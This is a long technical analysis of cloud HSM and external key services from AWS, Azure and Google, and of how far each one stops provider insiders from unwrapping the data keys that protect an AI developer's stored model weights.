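An imported root key is stored with other customers' keys in HSMs that AWS KMS staff administer. For more separation, a customer can rent its own HSM capacity in the provider's data centre through AWS CloudHSM or Azure Key Vault Managed HSM. The provider still owns, repairs and backs up these devices. The added protection therefore depends on what the provider's own logins allow and on whether an insider can use the root key without getting a copy of it.

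### Who can log in to a CloudHSM cluster

A CloudHSM cluster is a group of HSMs that hold the same keys and sit on the customer's private network in AWS. Each HSM serves one customer. Someone with the right permissions in the customer's AWS account can create or delete HSMs, but those permissions don't apply inside the device because, according to AWS, each HSM has its own users and checks their passwords itself.

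During CloudHSM setup, the customer signs the first HSM's certificate with its own private key and chooses the administrator's password. AWS also publishes a procedure for checking that the HSM is genuine. An insider would therefore find it harder to pass off a fake device than with BYOK, where the customer encrypts the root key with whatever public key AWS KMS supplies.

An answer on AWS's support forum, *Amazon CloudHSM security dubt*, lists the kinds of user. Three of them matter once the cluster is running:

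| User | Who holds the login | What the login allows |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator (crypto officer) | Customer | Creating users and changing passwords |
| Crypto user | Customer, or AWS KMS in a key store | Creating, importing, exporting, sharing and deleting keys, and encrypting and decrypting with them |
| Appliance user | AWS | Copying encrypted contents between HSMs, taking backups, monitoring the device and collecting its logs |

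An administrator can't use keys directly, but could change a crypto user's password and log in with the new one.

AWS says its appliance login gives it no access to keys or data. The login lets AWS extract the HSM's audit logs and publish them to the customer's account, so the customer receives the record of activity inside the HSM through AWS.

AWS also manages the firmware, an obvious place to hide code that leaks keys. But a third party maintains that firmware, and the HSM accepts only versions signed with a key that AWS doesn't have. An AWS insider would need outside help to install a malicious version.

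### Backups and copies

AWS backs up a CloudHSM cluster every day and whenever the customer adds or removes an HSM. According to AWS, a new HSM receives all the users, keys and policies of an existing one. Keys therefore leave the device in encrypted form without any action by the customer.

The HSM encrypts each backup under what AWS calls a unique, ephemeral key before sending it out. AWS stores the encrypted backup in a bucket that the service controls, and says that AWS can't decrypt it. According to study notes from Tutorials Dojo, a training company, the HSM encrypts the ephemeral key under a longer-lived key, which it derives from a manufacturer's key and an AWS key. If that is right, AWS couldn't open a backup with its key alone, but AWS and the manufacturer could perhaps open one together.

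The customer contributes no key to this scheme. According to another forum answer, *Usage of private key after cluster initialization*, restoring a backup doesn't require the customer's private key, and backups can be restored only to genuine HSMs in AWS, in the customer's own account.

According to AWS, a cluster created from a backup has the same users and keys as the original. An insider who got around the account restriction would therefore still need a crypto user's password to use the keys, and the HSM locks a user out after a fixed number of wrong guesses.

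Backups also make keys harder to delete, because a key the customer removes from the cluster survives in earlier backups. AWS tells customers to delete those backups too.

### The CloudHSM key store

A developer could use the cluster directly, encrypting the weights with their own software before storing them. EBS and S3 would then handle only ciphertext, and AWS KMS would not be involved. But if that software runs on a rented machine, the data keys and the crypto user's password are in guest memory, where a host administrator might reach them.

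Most AWS services can't call a CloudHSM cluster themselves. To have EBS encrypt the four volumes automatically under a root key in the cluster, the developer has to connect the cluster to AWS KMS as a "CloudHSM key store". AWS describes the arrangement as follows:

1. The developer creates a crypto user named kmsuser in the cluster and gives AWS KMS its password.
2. AWS KMS logs in as kmsuser, changes the password, and stores the new one in encrypted form.
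3. When the developer asks for a root key, AWS KMS has the cluster generate a 256-bit AES key that no user can export.
4. AWS KMS stays logged in for as long as the key store is connected, and sends the cluster each data key that needs unwrapping.

AWS KMS logs in to the developer's HSMs as kmsuser, with a password the developer doesn't know. The developer keeps the administrator's login and can take the kmsuser account back by disconnecting the key store and changing the password.

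The promise in step 3 depends on AWS KMS making the key non-exportable when it creates it, because crypto users can also create exportable keys. The developer can check afterwards by disconnecting the store, logging in as kmsuser and inspecting the keys that user owns.

### Using a root key without possessing it

Suppose an insider finds a way to send requests to the cluster as kmsuser, the account AWS KMS uses. The HSM won't export the root key, even to kmsuser, but it will decrypt whatever that account submits. The insider can therefore submit the four wrapped data keys, get them back unwrapped, and read any copy of the volumes.

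The customer's policies don't prevent this. According to AWS, key policies, account permissions and grants control who may use a root key in a key store, as they do for other AWS KMS keys. But AWS KMS applies those rules before it contacts the cluster. The HSM receives every request from the same logged-in user, so it can't distinguish the developer's requests from the insider's.

An insider without the root key is still limited, because opening another volume later takes another request, which fails if the developer has disconnected the key store by then. An insider with a copy of the root key could unwrap every past and future data key without contacting the cluster. If a company has 10,000 separately encrypted volumes, an insider without the root key would need 10,000 requests to open them all, and somebody might notice any one of those requests.

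A developer with four volumes gets much less from this protection. Volumes made from snapshots can reuse data keys, so the keys the insider obtained through the original four requests might open later copies too.

HSMs can divide permissions on a key among users more finely than a key store does. According to AWS's support article on sharing CloudHSM keys, a crypto user who receives a shared key can use it but can't export, delete or share it. The article also describes how to limit one user to wrapping with a key and another to unwrapping with it. In a key store, kmsuser owns the root key and both wraps and unwraps with it.

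The key store also weakens one of CloudHSM's assurances. AWS says it can't observe traffic between the client software and the HSM because only those two can decrypt it. In a key store, the client is AWS KMS, so AWS runs one end of the connection. The unwrapped data key probably reaches AWS KMS in plaintext, which then encrypts it for the Nitro card. With an ordinary root key, AWS KMS's own HSMs can encrypt the data key for the card before releasing it. AWS may have an equivalent protection for key stores. If it doesn't, the developer has moved the root key further from AWS KMS but exposed the data keys slightly more.

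Disconnecting the key store stops AWS KMS from using the root key. A developer who doubts that AWS KMS has stopped can change kmsuser's password in the HSM, log in with the new password, and delete the key. This is an advantage over BYOK, where the customer has to trust AWS that an imported key has been deleted.

The advantage lasts only if the developer also deletes the backups. Backups include the kmsuser account, whose password AWS KMS stored while the key store was connected. Changing the password in the live cluster doesn't change it in a backup. In principle, insiders in the two services who can restore that backup and recover the stored password could use the root key again.

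### How Azure Managed HSM handles requests

In Azure's service, nobody, including the customer, logs in to the HSM. Microsoft puts a program between the customer and the HSM and runs it in Intel SGX (Software Guard Extensions), a TEE that isolates part of a program, called an enclave, from the operating system and hypervisor.

Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM* describes a "pool" of three instances on servers in separate racks. Each instance pairs an enclave with one partition of an HSM adapter from the chip company Marvell. An adapter can hold dozens of partitions, so a customer of this "single-tenant" service gets exclusive use of partitions but not of whole adapters. Logged in as the adapter's owner, Microsoft can create, resize and delete partitions, and take backups that it can't read.

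When a pool starts, each enclave wipes its partition and sets a random username and password that no person sees. The pool then handles a request to unwrap a data key in four steps:

1. A client, such as Azure's storage service, opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
2. The enclave establishes who the client is through Microsoft Entra, the company's identity service.
3. It checks whether the pool's access rules allow this client to unwrap with this root key.
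4. The HSM partition unwraps the data key, and the enclave returns it to the client.

The rules in step 3 are separate from Azure's general role system, so someone who administers the customer's other Azure resources can't automatically use the keys. Only the enclave code can read or apply the rules. The customer appoints the pool's first administrators, but anyone with the Global Administrator role in the customer's Entra directory can also change the rules.

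Step 2 is a weaker point, because Microsoft runs Entra. An insider who could obtain valid credentials for the storage service's identity would pass both checks, and the enclave would unwrap the data keys as designed. The insider wouldn't have to read anything in the enclave or the HSM.

Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* announces an option to keep the root key outside Azure. It also mentions key attestation, which is cryptographic proof that the HSM generated a key and that the key is used only within the HSM. Attestation gives the customer better evidence of who possesses the key than AWS's written assurances do, but it doesn't show who has asked to use it.

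### The security domain

The security domain is an encrypted package for rebuilding a pool from scratch. It contains the private key that establishes ownership of the partitions, the partition credentials, the key that protects messages between the HSMs, and an initial backup. The customer must download it before the pool goes into service.

According to Microsoft's *Security domain*, the customer creates at least three RSA key pairs, sends Microsoft the public keys, and chooses how many of the private keys a recovery will need. The HSMs and enclaves generate the contents of the security domain, although Microsoft's announcement describes the customer as generating the whole domain.

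The enclave encrypts the package with a symmetric key and splits that key using Shamir's secret sharing. For a quorum of *k* shares, this method uses a random polynomial of degree *k* − 1 whose constant term is the secret, and each share is a point on its curve. If the quorum is two, the curve is a straight line. Two points determine the line, and the secret is where it crosses the vertical axis. A single point reveals nothing about the secret, because a line can be drawn through that point and any possible secret. The enclave encrypts each share with one of the customer's public keys. If the customer keeps the private keys offline with different people, a Microsoft insider cannot open the package, and neither can any one of the customer's employees alone.

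This is stronger than CloudHSM's backup scheme, in which the customer holds no part of the key. But the quorum protects only this package, and Azure needs the package only if all three instances fail at once. When one server fails, Microsoft's software starts a new instance elsewhere, and a surviving enclave sends it the pool's secrets without involving the customer.

The surviving enclave verifies the new one through attestation. The new enclave presents a report that identifies its code and the key that signed that code. The report is signed with keys derived from secrets Intel built into the processor. Microsoft says an enclave communicates only with code signed by the Managed HSM team's key. Only code signed with that key, running on the same processor, can decrypt the secrets that each instance saves to disk.

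A group of insiders who could get malicious code signed might start it as a replacement instance, receive the pool's secrets, and unwrap data keys for anyone they chose. Microsoft guards against this by keeping the signing key in the same system as the Windows signing key and barring other teams from using it. These controls look serious, but Microsoft runs them, and the customer's offline keys play no part in them.

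Malicious code would have a harder time copying the root keys, because the HSMs encrypt their messages to one another and the enclaves can relay but not read them. But each HSM checks that its partner has the same ownership certificate, and the enclaves hold the private key for that certificate. Someone with that key might be able to certify a fake HSM. Marvell's hardware may also require a manufacturer's certificate, which would block the attempt.

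### Microsoft's claim about physical access

Microsoft says that no operator can read the request handling, access control or key material, "even one with administrative or physical access to the host". That claim covers two kinds of hardware with different strengths:

| What an insider might want | What protects it | What the insider could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Root keys in plaintext | HSM | Unwrap data keys anywhere, without the pool |
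| Partition credentials | Enclave | Have the HSM use any root key in the pool |
| Access rules | Enclave | Learn who may use each key or, if able to change them, grant access |
| Data keys on their way back to a client | Enclave | Decrypt copied volumes |

Intel designed SGX to keep an enclave's memory from the operating system, the hypervisor and the people who run them, which supports the part of Microsoft's claim about administrative access. The exception is side-channel attacks, in which other software infers secrets from things like timing. Intel leaves enclave programmers to deal with these. Microsoft runs no customer workloads on these servers, so another customer couldn't easily mount such an attack, but a host administrator might.

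Intel claims less protection against physical access than Microsoft does. SGX encrypts the enclave's memory outside the processor, which should defeat someone who removes a memory module and reads it. But Intel considers attacks that use a device fitted between the processor and its memory to be outside SGX's threat model. Intel repeated this position in 2025, after researchers used such devices to attack enclaves, and recommended keeping the servers in physically secure places.

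Microsoft locks the racks, reserves the servers for its HSM team, and has outside auditors check its physical controls. A technician would probably find it very difficult to attach a device to one of these servers unnoticed. But that protection comes from locks and audits, so Microsoft's claim that technical means alone are enough is too strong for the enclave.

The claim is more convincing for the root keys, because the HSM has its own physical protection. However, a technician who broke into an enclave could get the contents of four volumes without removing the root keys from the adapter. The technician could take the partition credentials and use the root keys inside the adapter, or capture data keys as they passed through the enclave.

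### Google's versions

Google Cloud has two services of this kind. One of them, Single-tenant Cloud HSM, gives a customer its own HSM partitions, which it uses through the usual Cloud KMS interface. The customer approves administrative changes with a quorum of keys it holds. Google's storage services still call Cloud KMS to unwrap data keys, so the customer gains more control over possession of the root key than over its use. Google introduced the service in a limited number of regions.

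With Bare Metal Rack HSM, customers place their own HSMs in a facility that Google arranges, and Google supplies space, power and a network connection. Google's staff therefore need no login to the devices. Each customer has to arrange this with Google individually, so it suits a bank that already runs HSMs better than a small AI developer.

### What is left for each insider

None of these services gives the storage insider any new access to plaintext. The insider can copy CloudHSM backups and the files that Azure's enclaves save to disk, but both are encrypted.

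Key-service operators lose the most access, though how much depends on how the customer uses the HSM. If a developer uses CloudHSM directly, AWS KMS operators have no access, and CloudHSM operators have only the appliance login, which lets them copy the appliance's encrypted contents but not read or use the keys. If the developer connects CloudHSM to AWS KMS as a key store, an operator who could alter the KMS software could make KMS use the root key but still couldn't copy it. In Azure, the equivalent operator would have to get malicious code signed and released.

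A support engineer who can act as EBS or as Azure's storage service has nearly the same access as with an ordinary customer-managed key when the HSM is set up to unwrap data keys for those services. Neither HSM can verify that the service actually needs the key it requests. Using CloudHSM directly blocks this engineer, because the storage service then has no permission to use the root key.

For the host administrator at the GPU server, nothing has changed, because the data keys and weights arrive there as before.

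The HSMs are well defended against data-centre technicians. CloudHSM's devices erase their keys when they detect a breach of the casing. Azure's adapters also have Level 3 validation, but the processor beside an adapter is easier to attack.

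## Keys held outside the cloud: AWS External Key Store and its Azure counterpart

AWS houses CloudHSM clusters in its own buildings and makes their backups. A customer who wants to keep the root key outside those buildings can use an AWS external key store, or XKS. The root key stays in an external key manager, which can be an HSM in the customer's data centre, an HSM in another company's cloud, or ordinary software. When an AWS service needs a data key, AWS KMS sends the key manager a request to unwrap it. AWS says that EBS, S3 and more than 100 other services work with such keys without any change to their settings.

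AWS KMS contacts the key manager through a proxy, a program that the customer supplies and runs, which translates AWS's requests for the customer's make of key manager. AWS publishes the protocol, so anyone can write a proxy. The protocol has four requests: encrypt data, decrypt data, describe a key, and report whether the system is healthy. None of them creates, deletes or exports a key, so AWS can request an operation with the root key but not the key itself.

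### One unwrap through the external key store

Two keys protect each data key in this arrangement. AWS KMS generates one, *A*, and uses it only inside its own HSMs. The other, *C*, is the customer's root key in the external key manager.

When EBS needs a data key for a new volume, AWS KMS generates one, encrypts it with its own key material, and sends the result to the proxy. The customer's key manager encrypts it again with a key held outside AWS, and EBS stores the twice-encrypted data key beside the volume. AWS calls this double encryption.

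To attach the volume later, AWS and the customer remove the layers in reverse order:

1. EBS sends C(A(D)) to AWS KMS with a request to decrypt it.
2. AWS KMS checks the request against the key's policy and the customer's other permissions, as it would for any root key.
3. AWS KMS sends the proxy C(A(D)), the identifier of key C, and some information about the request. It signs the message with a secret that the customer supplied when setting up the key store.
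4. The proxy checks the signature and the time of the request, which should be within five minutes of its own clock. If the customer has set further rules, the proxy applies them.
5. The key manager removes the outer layer with C, and the proxy returns A(D) to AWS KMS.
6. An HSM in AWS KMS removes the inner layer with A. AWS KMS then sends D to the Nitro card.

The customer's key manager handles D only in the form A(D), so it never receives the plaintext data key. AWS receives it every time.

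AWS gives two reasons for the inner layer. It keeps the wrapped data key at least as strong as one from ordinary AWS KMS, even if the customer's key manager is poor, and it protects D on the way to the proxy. The inner layer also makes stealing C from the customer less useful than stealing an imported key, because the thief can decrypt only as far as A(D).

The customer can't decrypt the volumes alone either. Deleting the key's entry in AWS KMS also deletes A, and the customer can't rebuild the entry from C. An external key store therefore prevents AWS from decrypting without the customer, but AWS can still refuse to decrypt. A developer worried about refusal needs another copy of the weights elsewhere.

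The inner layer may also give an external key store an advantage over a CloudHSM key store, where the unwrapped data key probably reaches AWS KMS's hosts in plaintext. With an external key store, an AWS HSM removes the last layer internally and can encrypt the data key D for the Nitro card before releasing it.

In step 5, though, the hosts in AWS KMS receive A(D), and an insider who controlled those hosts could save it. The insider would then no longer need the customer's key for this volume. As long as A existed, an AWS HSM could remove the inner layer, even a month later with the proxy switched off. AWS presumably discards A(D) after each request, but the customer can't check.

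### What the proxy can check

Every decrypt request includes information that the proxy can use to decide whether to answer. AWS's *Control access to your external key store* lists the fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| awsPrincipalArn | The user, role or service that called AWS KMS |
| kmsViaService | The AWS service that called on a customer's behalf, if there was one |
| kmsKeyArn | The AWS KMS key, including its region and the account that owns it |
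| kmsOperation | The AWS KMS operation, such as Decrypt |
| kmsRequestId | An identifier that also appears in the customer's AWS log |
| awsSourceVpc | The private network that the call came from, where this applies |
| awsSourceVpce | The network endpoint that the call came through, where this applies |

A customer could let one user encrypt but not decrypt with a key, or accept a user's requests only when they come through a particular AWS service. The developer with four volumes might accept only decrypt requests that come from EBS for one key in one region. These rules are separate from the customer's policies inside AWS, so a request has to pass both.

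According to AWS, when one AWS service calls another, the caller field contains either a service name, such as ec2.amazonaws.com, or just "AWS Internal". For a volume attachment, the field may therefore identify EC2 but not the person who triggered the request. The request also doesn't include a reason for the access, whereas Google's counterpart can include one.

Nobody can approve these requests by hand as they arrive, because AWS KMS times out after 250 milliseconds. Approval has to be automatic or given in advance.

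### Requests from an insider

AWS writes all of this information. The signature shows that nobody changed the message on the way to the proxy, but not that the contents were true when AWS KMS signed them. The protocol doesn't require the proxy to validate the fields beyond checking the signature.

A support engineer who could act as EBS would produce a request with the right service, key and operation, and the proxy would answer it. A key-service operator who controlled the software that writes the requests could name any caller in them.

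The proxy also can't tell where the data key will go. Version 1 of the protocol has no attestation fields to identify the code about to receive the key, though AWS says it may add them. It doesn't include the public key to which AWS KMS will encrypt D either, so if an insider substituted another machine's public key during a genuine attachment, the request to the proxy would look the same.

The signing secret offers little protection here, because AWS KMS holds it. AWS warns that anyone with the secret can call the proxy successfully. A thief outside AWS would get only A(D) and would still need an AWS HSM to decrypt it. A stolen secret is therefore most useful to someone who works at AWS or has a partner there.

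Proxies could once also check that a request came from AWS KMS by requiring a certificate from it, a method known as mutual TLS. A change in the rules for Google's Chrome browser then stopped public certificate authorities in Chrome's root store from issuing the kind of certificate AWS KMS needs. AWS says that a proxy that still requires one after June 15, 2026 can't communicate with AWS KMS, so customers now have to rely on the shared secret.

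The proxy can enforce some rules without relying on anything AWS writes. A developer who starts the model at eight each morning could have the proxy use its own clock to refuse every request after nine. The protocol also lets a proxy set its own request limits, so the developer's deployment software could have it allow four unwraps in the next minute and refuse any others. An insider would then have to act within that minute. If the insider used one of the four unwraps, a genuine attachment would fail, and the developer would have a reason to investigate.

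### Two sets of logs

An external key store gives the customer a log that AWS doesn't write. When the developer attaches the four volumes to one machine, AWS's log and the proxy's log each get four unwrap entries, and the key manager can record four of its own. Creating the volumes would already have left four encryption entries in each log. AWS recommends that the proxy record the request identifier so that the customer can match each entry with one in AWS's log.

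If an insider has the four data keys unwrapped separately, four more lines appear in the customer's log. A developer who starts one machine a day would find eight lines instead of the expected four, but one who starts 2,000 would find 8,004 instead of 8,000, which nobody would notice by eye. Software could find the extra four by checking every line against AWS's log and the developer's own list of started machines. If the insider suppressed the entries in AWS's log, the four lines would have no match there, and if the insider left those entries alone, the lines would still match no machine on the developer's list.

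Unlike AWS's log, the proxy's log doesn't show which volume each unwrap was for, because the proxy receives no field for the volume. A customer who doesn't want to depend on AWS for this information could have the proxy record the authentication tag, a 16-byte check value that accompanies each wrapped data key. The protocol forbids logging what the key manager decrypts, but a tag reveals nothing about D. If the same tag appeared twice on a day when the developer had attached that volume once, someone had unwrapped the key a second time.

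How independent the log is also depends on where the proxy runs. AWS allows customers to run it on a rented AWS machine and keep only the key manager outside. An engineer who writes as jeremylem built a small version of this in 2026, running the proxy on an AWS machine and keeping the root key in a software HSM on a Mac. S3 encrypted and decrypted a test file using the key on the Mac. This layout is convenient because AWS KMS needs the proxy to have a proper web address and certificate. But it puts the rules, the signing secret and the proxy's access to the key manager in the memory of an AWS machine, where a host administrator might reach them. AWS also suggests sending proxy logs to CloudWatch, its own monitoring service. A customer who wants a record that AWS can't alter should keep at least one copy elsewhere.

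Even a perfect log can't prove to a court that AWS sent a given request, because AWS and the customer share the signing secret and the customer could have produced any signed request in the log. The customer can still use the log to learn that something happened.

The more serious gap is that an insider can copy D during a genuine attachment, either from inside AWS KMS or from the host. This requires no extra unwrap, so it adds no entry to any log and the proxy receives no extra request that it could refuse.

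### The shut-off switch

AWS describes the proxy as a kill switch for the customer. Once the customer turns it off, every new request to encrypt or decrypt with the external keys fails, but data keys already released keep working.

Customers can stop AWS from using their keys by disabling the key or disconnecting the key store in AWS KMS, turning off the proxy, or disabling the root key in their own key manager. The first two methods rely on AWS's software. The other two don't, so they are safer for a customer who suspects an AWS insider. AWS KMS and the key manager keep separate records of whether a key is enabled, and an unwrap can succeed only if the key is enabled in both.

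This is the clearest improvement over an imported key, because AWS never had C and the customer doesn't have to trust AWS to delete anything. The switch is also quick to reverse, because the customer doesn't have to import anything again.

AWS goes further and says that if the customer permanently withdraws access, encrypted data left in AWS is effectively destroyed. That is true if nobody kept a data key or an A(D) from an earlier unwrap. As jeremylem points out, AWS could have retained data keys or plaintext while it had legitimate access, and a court could then order it to hand them over. AWS has had fewer chances to keep anything for a volume that the developer hasn't attached since creating it, though it did generate the data key.

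### Response times and request rates

AWS's *Create an external key store* recommends a network round trip of 35 milliseconds or less between the AWS region and the customer's key manager. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the cable between them can be at most about 3,500 kilometres long to meet that recommendation, and other network delays reduce that distance. A company in London could probably serve an AWS region in Frankfurt, but not one in Virginia.

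The limit is this tight because one request can take several round trips. AWS counts one to open the connection, another to set up encryption, and a third for the request and its answer. At 35 milliseconds each, they take 105 of the 250 milliseconds, leaving 145 for the proxy and the key manager. In a sample test that AWS includes with the protocol, a request on a new connection took 304 milliseconds, most of it spent setting up encryption, and would have timed out in AWS KMS. Keeping the connection open between requests would avoid most of the delay.

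Request rates matter more to a developer with many machines. AWS's *Request quotas* gives a limit of 1,800 requests a second for each external key store. Two thousand machines attaching four volumes each need 8,000 unwraps, which take at least 4.4 seconds at that rate. If all the requests arrived in the same second, AWS KMS would reject most of them, and EBS would have to retry. AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether customers can raise the limit. The quota table lists it as fixed, but the protocol allows an increase if customers show that their equipment can handle the higher rate.

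A few seconds' delay matters little to machines that take minutes to load a model. But without S3 Bucket Keys, loading the 1.4-terabyte model from S3 in 64-megabyte pieces takes about 22,000 unwraps. Two thousand machines would need 44 million, which would take nearly seven hours at 1,800 a second. A developer with a fleet of this size would almost have to turn on Bucket Keys, and the proxy would then no longer receive most of the separate requests it could have refused or logged.

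### Outages

The customer's equipment also has to be working whenever AWS needs a data key. Suppose the proxy and key manager together are available 99.9 percent of the time, and the network link to AWS 99.95 percent. If they fail independently, both are working about 99.85 percent of the time (0.999 × 0.9995), which leaves about 13 hours of downtime a year. Failures in AWS KMS itself would add to this.

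AWS recommends at least two key managers that share the same keys. If the customer also duplicates the proxy, and the two sets of equipment fail independently, both would be down at once for about half a minute a year. The network link would then cause nearly all of the expected outage, about 4.4 hours a year. Two key managers in the same building can lose power together, so actual downtime would be higher.

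An AWS product manager, quoted in the company's announcement, compared using External Key Store to running "your own tunnel to oxygen through a very fragile path". During an outage, a model already in use keeps working, but the developer can't replace its machine if it fails, add machines when demand rises, or fetch encrypted files from S3.

Customers can also lock themselves out. If the proxy runs on an AWS machine whose disk depends on the external root key, the machine can't restart after a failure, because the proxy needed to unlock the disk is stored on it. AWS warns customers to look for such circular dependencies.

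Faulty software is another risk. When jeremylem compiled AWS's sample proxy for normal use, a bug made it describe a 256-bit AES key as "RSA_0", and AWS KMS rejected the key. The same code worked in a test build. That bug appeared during setup and only caused a delay, but a fault that corrupted a wrapped data key could make a whole 350-gigabyte volume unreadable. To guard against this, AWS's protocol recommends that the proxy try decrypting each newly wrapped data key before returning it to AWS KMS with a checksum.

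### External keys in Azure

In July 2026 Microsoft opened a public preview of external key management for Azure. Customers have to ask their Microsoft account team for access. As with AWS, the customer runs a proxy in front of a key manager that the customer can disconnect, but several details differ.

Azure's storage and database services reach the proxy through Managed HSM, the dedicated service in which an enclave checks each request, rather than through an ordinary key vault. The customer therefore rents a pool of HSMs from Microsoft as well as running one outside the cloud. An insider who wanted to use the root key would have to satisfy the enclave's access rules and then the proxy's.

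Microsoft uses mutual TLS between Managed HSM and the proxy, a method AWS KMS can no longer use. Stealing a password would therefore not be enough to impersonate Azure, but mutual TLS wouldn't stop an insider who got Managed HSM itself to send a request.

Azure may also have no equivalent of AWS's inner layer. *Taking Control of Cloud Encryption* (2026), from the HSM manufacturer Entrust, says that Managed HSM delegates wrapping and unwrapping to the customer's side. Fortanix, another vendor, says that Azure holds only a reference to the external key. Neither vendor mentions a second key inside Azure, and nor does Microsoft. If there isn't one, the customer's key manager unwraps each data key completely and sends it back to Azure. The customer could then unwrap its data keys without Microsoft's help, which AWS's design prevents. But a thief who broke into the customer's proxy might collect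 plaintext data keys, whereas under AWS's design the thief would get only A(D).

*Azure Managed HSM External Key Management*, a guide from the Swiss HSM manufacturer Securosys, says that Managed HSM also stops waiting after 250 milliseconds. A sample log from Securosys includes a correlation identifier and the name of the HSM pool, which would help a customer match its records with Azure's. To apply rules as specific as AWS's fields allow, a proxy would also need to identify the Azure service making each request.

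Some of this could change before the full release. Eviden's *EKM (External Key Management)* describes a key manager built for version 0.1-preview of Microsoft's protocol. For now, Microsoft supports external keys only for protecting stored data, and its availability guarantee for Managed HSM ends where Managed HSM calls the customer's proxy.

### The advice against external keys

Both companies advise most customers not to use these products. AWS says that for most customers the risks to availability and response times will outweigh "the perceived security benefits". It recommends ordinary AWS KMS keys, and mentions imported keys and CloudHSM as alternatives. Microsoft says that customers should use external keys only when a regulation or contract requires them, and that the purpose is not to raise "baseline security". It recommends Managed HSM instead.

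The companies have an interest in this advice, though a direct financial motive is hard to find. AWS charges $1 a month for a root key wherever the customer keeps it, and nothing extra for the external key store. Microsoft sells Managed HSM to customers with or without external keys. Their larger interest is probably their reputation. If customers believed that keys had to leave a provider's data centres, the provider would have trouble selling the key service it runs there. It would also get support calls about outages in equipment it doesn't run. HSM manufacturers such as Entrust have the opposite interest, since external keys give customers a reason to buy their products.

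The providers are right about availability. Thirteen hours of outage a year is a lot for a service that must be able to start new machines at any time, and reducing it means buying and running duplicate equipment. AWS also reports that customers who asked for external keys without being legally required to use them all chose something else once they understood the drawbacks. This is the company's own account, but it is easy to believe.

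Microsoft's claim that external keys don't raise baseline security is too strong, at least for insiders who work on the key service. When the customer switches off an external key manager, nobody at the provider can use the root key, and this doesn't depend on the provider's software carrying out a command. Neither Managed HSM nor an ordinary AWS KMS key offers this protection. AWS also lists independent authorisation and a separate audit trail among the reasons to choose an external key store, and both are security benefits.

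Microsoft is right about insiders who work on the machines. After building a working system, jeremylem, who has no competing product to sell, reached much the same view. He says external keys give customers more control over operations but don't protect them from a malicious provider, because the provider handles the plaintext anyway. He recommends that anyone who sees the provider itself as the threat encrypt data before upload or not use the cloud.

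How useful an external key store is to an AI developer depends mostly on how often the model runs. If the model runs all day on rented GPUs, the developer pays for the proxy and the HSMs and risks outages, while AWS still has the data keys and the weights. If the model sits in storage for a year, the developer can leave the proxy off, outages hardly matter, and no one at AWS can start a new unwrap. But deleting an imported key protects a stored model nearly as well at much lower cost. An external key store is probably most useful for a model that starts a few times a week, when the developer wants to approve and count each start.

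### How the five insiders are affected

- The storage insider can copy the same volumes, with wrapped data keys that now have two layers of encryption. Opening them takes an AWS HSM and an answer from the customer's key manager. While the proxy is off, a partner inside AWS KMS can help only by having kept something from an earlier unwrap.
- The host administrator at the GPU server again loses nothing. If the customer also runs the proxy on an AWS machine, the administrator of that machine might be able to bypass the proxy's rules and use the root key.
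- The key-service operator can't copy the root key, because AWS doesn't have it. An operator who controlled the software of AWS KMS could still request its use while the proxy was on, at the risk of a refusal or an unexplained line in the customer's log. Saving data keys, or A(D), during genuine requests would avoid that risk. In Azure, the equivalent operator would first need to get malicious code into Managed HSM.
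- A support or service engineer who can act as EBS or as Azure's storage service still produces requests that look ordinary. The customer's best defences are rules based on its own schedule and a comparison of the logs. Both work much better for a developer who attaches four volumes a day than for one who attaches 8,000.
- The data-centre technician no longer has the customer's root key anywhere in the building. The GPU server is still there, with the weights in its memory.

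## Keys that answer only for stated reasons: Google Cloud External Key Manager

Google Cloud External Key Manager (Cloud EKM) can include a reason for the access when it sends an unwrap request to a customer's external key manager. The equivalent AWS request identifies the calling service but gives no reason. Google's reason code shows, for example, whether the customer is starting a machine or a Google engineer is working on a support case. The customer can set the key manager to unwrap data keys for the machine and refuse the engineer.

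The arrangement otherwise resembles AWS's external key store, including the inner layer of encryption, and Google's services still receive the unwrapped data key each time. The codes therefore affect who can have the root key used, but not who holds it.

### Who creates, rotates and destroys the key

Google Cloud can reach the key manager over the internet or over a private network. The connection limits how the customer can manage the root key:

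| Mode | Connection | Creating the root key | Rotating and destroying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manually managed | Internet or private network | The customer creates it in the key manager, then registers it in Cloud KMS | The customer makes each change twice, in the key manager and in Cloud KMS |
| Coordinated | Private network | The customer orders a key in Cloud KMS, and Google has the key manager create it | The customer orders the change in Cloud KMS, and Google passes the request on |
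| Partner-managed | Private network | The partner | The partner |

Coordinated keys are more convenient, partly because Cloud KMS can rotate them on a schedule. But a Google insider who could send management requests might sabotage the customer by ordering the key manager to destroy the root key. The customer can block such requests by revoking Google's permission in the key manager. Managing keys manually doesn't rule out sabotage, because the volumes are also unreadable without the inner key, which Google keeps in every mode.

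In the partner-managed mode, another company runs the key manager for the customer. Google Cloud's *Strengthening our European data sovereignty offerings with Assured Workloads for EU* lists T-Systems in Germany, Thales in France and Minsait in Spain as partners for Google's sovereign cloud services. This mode suits a business that can't run its own HSMs, but the customer also has to trust the partner's employees. Because of the inner layer, a dishonest partner employee would still need help from someone at Google to unwrap a data key.

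### The reason codes

Google calls the codes Key Access Justifications. They began with a large German bank that was worried about changing privacy rules, according to GCP Podcast's *Assured Workloads with Key Access Justifications with Bryce Buffaloe and Seth Denney*, an interview with the product manager and the technical lead. Whenever a Google system needs to encrypt or decrypt with an enrolled root key, it generates a code and attaches it to the request. The customer's policy lists which codes to allow.

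Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* defines twelve. Ten of them are in this table, grouped by who started the access:

| Started by | Code | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS | Anything the customer's accounts have permission to do, including side effects such as logging |
| Automated system | GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION | Backups, indexing, caching, error detection and key health checks |
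| Google employee | CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT | Work on a support case that the customer opened |
| Google employee | GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE | Debugging, repairing failed or corrupted storage, and proactive support |
| Google employee | GOOGLE_RESPONSE_TO_PRODUCTION_ALERT | Investigating a suspected outage, or recovering from one |
| Google employee | GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW | Checks for security, fraud, abuse or compliance |
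| Google employee | THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST | Legal requests and legal process |
| Unclear | REASON_UNSPECIFIED | Google has no reason available, perhaps because of a bug |
| Unclear | REASON_NOT_EXPECTED | A service involved in the request doesn't fully support the codes |
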